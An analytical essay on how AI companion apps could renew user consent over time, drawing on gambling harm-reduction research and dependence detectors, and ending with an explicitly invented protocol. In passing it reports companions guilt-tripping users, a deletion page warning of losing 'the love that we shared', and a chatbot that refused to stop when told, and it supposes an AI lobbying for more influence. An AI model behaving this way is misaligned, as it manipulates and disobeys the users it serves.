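No law described above requires a company to ask Ruth whether she still agrees to its AI's influence, but several researchers have proposed that companies, or the AI systems themselves, should ask. Most of the evidence on whether this would work comes from gambling, where companies already use pop-up messages, spending limits and voluntary bans to help customers who struggle to stop.

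### Proposals for continual consent

Jones, Kaufman and Edenberg called for "continual consent" in *AI and the Ethics of Automating Consent* (2018). Their focus was mainly personal data, according to a summary by their publisher, the IEEE Computer Society. AI systems find connections that nobody foresaw, so a notice written at sign-up can't list everything a company will later do. AI can also draw information out of people in unexpected or manipulative ways. They accepted that software might improve consent by giving notice or choosing on a person's behalf, but they wanted the two sides to build a partnership with ongoing consent.

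In *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, Bhat (2025) applies this idea to the characters on Character.AI and calls the result "dynamic consent scaffolding". The character would ask how quickly the user wants the relationship to deepen and would point out imbalances of power. Prompts would invite her to renegotiate what she agreed to, and the character would periodically reaffirm that she is in control. Bhat also suggests "speed bumps", such as a mid-conversation reminder that the character is a language model.

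Bhat surveyed 344 Character.AI users about their experiences but did not test the scaffolding on them. Bhat recruited them from two Reddit communities, one of them for people trying to quit, so the 77% whose answers described some loss of control can't be taken as the rate among users in general. One answer still shows a problem for the proposal. The person had deleted the app three times and kept reinstalling it, so telling them that they were in control would have been false.

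### Choosing when to ask

A company could ask everyone at fixed intervals, such as every six months. This needs no monitoring, but it treats a man who chats for ten minutes a week the same as Ruth, and it could miss months in which her use grows quickly. Asking more often brings the consent fatigue that medical researchers worry about. Jones told Dazed, a magazine, that consent must be "specific, informed, freely given, and revocable", and that technology companies' requests usually fail at least two of these tests. Her example of a better approach was a phone's request for camera access, which appears when an app needs the camera. But the same article cites cookie notices as a sign that repeated requests easily lose their effect.

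The company could instead ask when something has changed. When it replaces the model, it can ask then without monitoring anyone. It also knows how long each person uses the app, so it could ask when their use has doubled and stayed there for a month. Ruth would reach that point at 40 minutes a day, long before she panicked during outages. Asking early helps because she could still refuse fairly easily.

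Hours of use are a crude measure of dependence, however. In the teenagers' posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, dependence showed less in how often people used a companion than in what they put second to it. A user who stops seeing her friends may have more need to be asked again about her consent than one who chats for longer but still sees her friends.

### What the question should tell her

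Research on gambling gives some support for interrupting people with information. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 studies of messages that appear on screen during play. On average, the messages improved measures of behavior, such as how much people bet, by 0.51 standard deviations, and measures of thinking, such as how much people remembered, by 0.41. These effects were moderate but short-term, and they varied widely between studies.

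*Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* (Riley, Oakes and Lawn, 2024), a review of 55 studies, was less encouraging. It found the evidence on general pop-up messages mixed and inconclusive. In one study, people gambled more after seeing negative messages or messages that asked them to assess themselves.

Information about a person's own behavior looks more promising. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes a study of about 70,000 online slot machine players. More of them ended their session after a message comparing their play with other people's than after a plainer message. Riley and colleagues review another study, in which casino customers who had underestimated their losses learned the true figure. They said it hadn't influenced them, but records showed that they spent less over the next three months.

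So the system should show Ruth that she has gone from 20 minutes a day to three hours, preferably beside the reason she gave for joining. This could upset her. Riley and colleagues cite a study in which people with gambling problems became very distressed when they realised how much they had lost.

Ruth also needs to know what she is permitting. In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) argue that consent should require evidence that the person understood, which companies could get with the kind of short test they already use in online staff training. Before Ruth could let her AI promote paid upgrades, she might have to answer a question showing she understands that she is allowing this. This would be much better than relying on terms she hasn't read, but it tests only whether she is informed, and someone who can't bear to leave the AI could still get every answer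 right.

The wording of a consent check matters too. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* describes a 2026 opinion paper by Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo. They argue that reminding an isolated person that her only source of support isn't human may make her feel more alone, and in extreme cases might contribute to suicidal thoughts. They add that people often confide in a chatbot because they know it isn't human and won't judge them, and that confiding makes them more attached.

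That is an argument against both Bhat's mid-conversation reminder and the reminders that several states now require. It rests on studies of how people relate to chatbots, not on an experiment with the reminders. The researchers think reminders could still help in less emotional conversations. When the AI asks Ruth about consent, it can avoid the risk by telling her how her use has changed and what it may do, without repeating that her companion isn't real.

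### Silence and refusal

Suppose Ruth ignores the question. If the company counts her silence as a yes, it is again relying on tacit consent. If it locks her out until she answers, the lockout is much like an outage that she can end by saying yes, so she probably will. A better default is to let the conversations continue but switch off anything that needed her consent, such as sales pitches. Then she loses nothing she relies on by not answering, and the company has a reason to make the question easy to find.

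If a user can refuse only by closing her account, her answer mostly shows how badly she needs the AI. A gentler mode would let her refuse the sales pitches, the pleas to stay and the comments about her friends while keeping the companion.

Companies can probably build such a mode, since Kirk and colleagues could adjust how relationship-seeking their model was. But their most relationship-avoiding versions were also cold, and a companion that suddenly turned cold could hurt its user. One user in *From Reliance to Overreliance* complained that her companion had stopped sending her messages, flowers and poems. If the gentler mode felt like losing the companion's affection, people would refuse it for the same reason they refuse to leave. The mode should therefore keep the companion's memory and warmth, at least at first.

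### Detecting dependence in conversations

A company could also look for dependence in what people write. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen and colleagues tested how well language models can do this, using Character.AI and Replika conversations that 110 adults had donated. They drew on earlier research to list 14 behaviors that may indicate overreliance, and three to five people then labelled each conversation message by message.

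Of the 114 conversations, 63% contained at least one of these behaviors, but only 10.5% showed signs that the relationship had harmed the user. A company that asked for consent again after a single such behavior would therefore ask most of its users. The researchers recommend responding only when the behaviors recur and appear in combination.

They then asked three openly available models (Gemma, Kimi and GLM) to find each behavior. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of real cases a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 1. Twelve of the 14 behaviors met the researchers' standard, which included a score of at least 0.70, in at least one setup. These are some of the results:

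| Behavior | Messages showing it | Best F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing details of one's private life | 608 | 0.85 |
| Treating the AI as a real companion | 457 | 0.70 |
| Relying on the AI for comfort or closeness | 178 | 0.78 |
| Letting the AI judge one's feelings or big decisions | 87 | 0.93 |
| Describing the AI as uniquely understanding or irreplaceable | 16 | 0.96 |
| Feeling less need to talk to other people | 5 | 0 |
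| Returning compulsively | 1 | 0 |

The detectors failed on two of the behaviors that matter most here. There were so few examples that we may not learn much from this about how easy they are to detect. But compulsive return is also hard to see in a transcript. Usage records would better show whether someone keeps coming back.

The scores also make the detectors look more accurate than they would be in daily use. The researchers tested them on sets in which one message in five showed the behavior, but only about 1.4% of all users' messages showed reliance on the AI for comfort. If the detector for this behavior caught 78% of real cases in the test and 78% of its alarms were correct, it would have wrongly flagged about 5.4% of the other messages. Out of 10,000 ordinary messages, about 140 would show the behavior. The detector would catch 110 of them and raise about 530 false alarms, so five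 alarms in six would be wrong.

This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the researchers deliberately made half of the other messages hard to tell apart from real cases. Waiting for a repeated pattern would also remove many false alarms, but not all, since someone who naturally writes affectionately might trigger the detector every day. The researchers also manually removed 41 storytelling transcripts, whereas a company's detector would have to tell Ayrin's games with Leo from a real crisis by itself.

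*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with software that labels conversations in which people experienced psychological harm. The software raises false alarms, so the researchers recommend using it only for broad statistics or to choose conversations for people to check. If a company followed this advice, its staff would read some of Ruth's most intimate messages to decide whether to ask for her consent.

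A false alarm does much more harm if it restricts a relationship that someone values than if it leads to one polite question, so Nguyen and colleagues want stronger evidence for more severe responses. They also warn that monitoring could become surveillance, and that companies could use its results to increase engagement. Because the results could help a sales department target users who find it very hard to leave, a company should delete them quickly and keep them away from anyone responsible for sales.

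Asking the user directly is less intrusive because no one has to read her chats. Ruth could take a minute to answer questions like those in Hwang and colleagues' survey, such as whether she spends more time with her companion than she intended. But she has a reason to hide her dependence if she thinks she will lose the companion by answering honestly, which is another argument for a gentler mode.

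### When she depends on the one who asks

*Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) sets out criteria for valid consent to AI systems. The person must be paying enough attention, must not be misled, and must not be under the power or influence of the party asking. Ruth meets the last criterion in month one but probably not in month eight. Singh suggests that an AI would need extensive dialogue with a user to check some of the criteria. If the AI is a companion, that dialogue would give it more opportunity to influence the user's answer.

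Some companions already make users feel that their answers could hurt the companion. In Chen and Hiniker's study, one man asked his companion how it was. It replied that because he was tired of studying, it had wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. If the same companion asked whether he still consented, saying no would feel like abandoning it. Character.AI has also used this kind of pressure. A screenshot in Bhat's paper shows that its account deletion page warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared".

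Bhat's proposal is weakest where it has the character ask for consent. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) argues that a companion's sympathetic replies don't come from an independent source, because the provider sets its tone and limits and can change them. So when the companion asks Ruth for permission, the request comes from the company, even though it sounds like a friend's.

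If the company asked on a plain screen, Ruth would no longer hear the question from a friend, but she would still fear losing the AI. Researchers and gambling regulators have tried or suggested three ways to deal with this: asking after a break, having someone else ask, and letting people set limits before the need develops.

#### Asking after a break

Levy's account of addiction implies that people choose better when temptation is distant. Gambling studies suggest that a short break doesn't provide enough distance. Riley and colleagues report that a 90-second pause after an hour's play had no effect on 7,190 Norwegian gamblers. In a laboratory study of 141 students, cravings rose after a forced break, and rose more after an eight-minute break than a three-minute one. If AI companions work similarly, a brief lockout would strengthen Ruth's craving, making it a bad time to ask whether she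 still consents.

Longer breaks seem to work better. One online gambling company imposed a 60-minute break on customers who had made ten deposits within 24 hours. Among 2,021 British customers, the share who stopped gambling rose from 0.1% to 45% on the day of a break. This wasn't a randomised trial, and some customers may have run out of money. In a randomised trial of a seven-day ban, gamblers' cravings and mistaken beliefs about gambling decreased, but their gambling habits had not changed shortly after the ban.

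That last result is more useful for consent than it sounds, because the aim of the break is to get a clearer answer from Ruth, whether or not she then uses the AI less. A week may still be too short. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a week away removes only a tenth of her habit, and halving it takes about seven weeks.

Many people would not complete a seven-week break. Riley and colleagues describe a scheme in which gamblers could ban themselves from several venues at once, and about a third broke the ban. In another study, more than two thirds of online poker players went back to gambling after their first ban. A company shouldn't force a lonely person to go seven weeks without her main source of comfort just to improve her consent. It could offer a voluntary break and promise to keep the companion unchanged, but the people who accept will tend to be those who can manage without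 it.

#### Asking through someone else

An independent service could ask Ruth again for her consent by letter, by phone or on a separate website, much as a research nurse, rather than the patient's own doctor, sometimes asks for a patient's consent.

Some evidence suggests that contacting users outside a product can reduce how much they use it. In a Norwegian trial, researchers randomly chose some of a gambling company's top 5% of customers by spending to receive feedback by phone or letter. The trial found larger reductions in gambling over the following year among these customers than among similar customers who heard nothing. It didn't compare an independent caller with the company's own staff, and the result may be due to the feedback itself rather than to how it was delivered.

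Giving other people more power than this would be harder to justify. In some places, a relative or a casino can have a gambler banned without her agreement. One study found that eight years later, imposed and voluntary bans had reduced gambling about equally. But Ruth is competent, and a sister who dislikes chatbots might ban a companion that does Ruth good. If Ruth wants help, her sister should help her think about the question, but Ruth should decide.

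The service would also need to be financially independent of the company. Riley and colleagues describe an analysis of gambling venues in which staff responded properly to only 7% of customers who showed signs of a problem. The analysts suspected a conflict between protecting customers and earning from them. A neutral service would stop Ruth from saying yes to please her companion, but she could still say yes because she can't imagine her evenings without it.

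#### Setting limits at the start

With precommitment, a person decides before she becomes dependent. Gambling sites already let customers do this by setting spending limits. *Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* explains that a lowered limit usually takes effect at once, but a customer who raises hers has to wait. The delay gives her time to reconsider without binding her forever.

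Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019), in *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, tested whether prompting people to set a deposit limit reduces how intensely they gamble. They randomly assigned new customers of an online gambling company to see the prompt at registration, just before their first deposit, just after it, or not at all. The analysis included 4,328 people in Finland who mainly played slot machines.

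| When customers saw the prompt | Share who set a limit |
|---|---|
| At registration | 45.0% |
| Before the first deposit | 38.8% |
| After the first deposit | 21.9% |
| Never | 6.5% |

So people are much more willing to set a limit if someone asks them before they start. But over 90 days, the groups who saw a prompt lost as much money as the group who didn't, and the same was true of the most active tenth of players.

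The limits may have been too weak to matter. Customers could choose any amount, and the message they saw when they reached the limit included a link to change it. Between 29% and 39% of those who set a limit after a prompt later raised or removed it, even though the change took seven days. Most customers also gambled on only a few days, so they had little to cut. By contrast, Allcott and colleagues found that time limits reduced phone use by 16%, but their participants already had a habit and knew roughly how large it was. Ruth would be choosing on her first day, when projection bias is strongest.

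Even if limits don't reduce her use, they could help with consent. If Ruth sets a limit of 30 minutes, she gives the company some indication of what she is agreeing to, and it can't easily claim that she invited the AI to keep her talking for three hours. It could also be informative if she later raises or removes the limit. In Ivanova and colleagues' trial, customers who did so lost more money than those who kept their limits, and the researchers suggest using this to identify people who may need help. A companion app could ask about consent when a user raises a limit, without reading any messages.

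### An illustrative protocol for Ruth

The following protocol is an invented illustration that combines these ideas. No company uses it, and the specific numbers are guesses.

1. **On the first day**, the app asks Ruth why she is joining, and she writes that she wants to get better at talking to people. It suggests a daily limit, and she chooses 30 minutes. She can lower it at once, but raising it takes seven days. Sales pitches, pleas to stay and advice about her friendships are off unless she turns each one on.
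2. **The app asks again** if the company replaces the model, if her use doubles for four weeks, or if she raises her limit. Otherwise it asks once a year. It doesn't search her messages for signs of dependence.
3. **An independent service sends the question** by email on a weekend morning, without the companion's name or picture. It shows her use in the first month and the last month, with the reason she gave for joining. It asks how she would feel if the app were unavailable for a week, and offers her a break before she decides.
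4. **She answers separately** for each kind of influence. Turning one off works immediately. Turning one on takes seven days, and she must first answer a question showing that she understands it.
5. **If she refuses or doesn't answer**, she keeps the same companion, with its memory and warmth, but the optional kinds of influence stay off.
6. **The company receives only her settings.** The service deletes her answer about going without the app, so nobody can use it to sell her anything.

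Suppose Ruth raises her limit in month three and gets the email. She sees that her use has doubled, remembers why she joined, and leaves everything off. When she says goodbye in month eight, the AI lets her go and doesn't tell her to skip the visit to her friends. She may still use it for three hours a day, because the protocol limits what the AI may do with her dependence but doesn't prevent the dependence.

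It could also fail if the AI lobbied Ruth between emails by telling her how much closer they could be with different settings. The company would have to forbid this and test for it, since AI companions don't always obey instructions. When one teenager in Namvarpour and colleagues' study told a chatbot to stop, it replied that it would continue.

The triggers could miss her. If she split her time between two apps, neither would have a record of her total use. Someone who checks in for two minutes 30 times a day might become dependent without her hours doubling. A detector that read her messages might catch such cases, but it would intrude on her privacy and raise false alarms, as described above.

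Ruth might also turn everything on. In month eight, she could read the email carefully, pass the test, wait seven days and still choose the advice about her friends because she now trusts the AI more than she trusts them. The delay protects her from a decision made late at night but does little if her wishes have changed permanently.

Finally, the company might comply in a way that defeats the purpose, for example by making the gentler mode so dull that nobody keeps it. A regulator could check for this by comparing the two modes on how long the companion's replies are and how well it remembers things.

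A randomised trial could show how much users' answers depend on who asks. Researchers would assign willing users to get the same question from their companion, a plain company screen or an independent service, with the same gentler mode available to everyone. If many more people said yes to the companion, some of them would have done so because of who asked. The researchers could then offer each group a week's break and ask again. Companies that already test which replies keep people talking could run this trial with the same tools.
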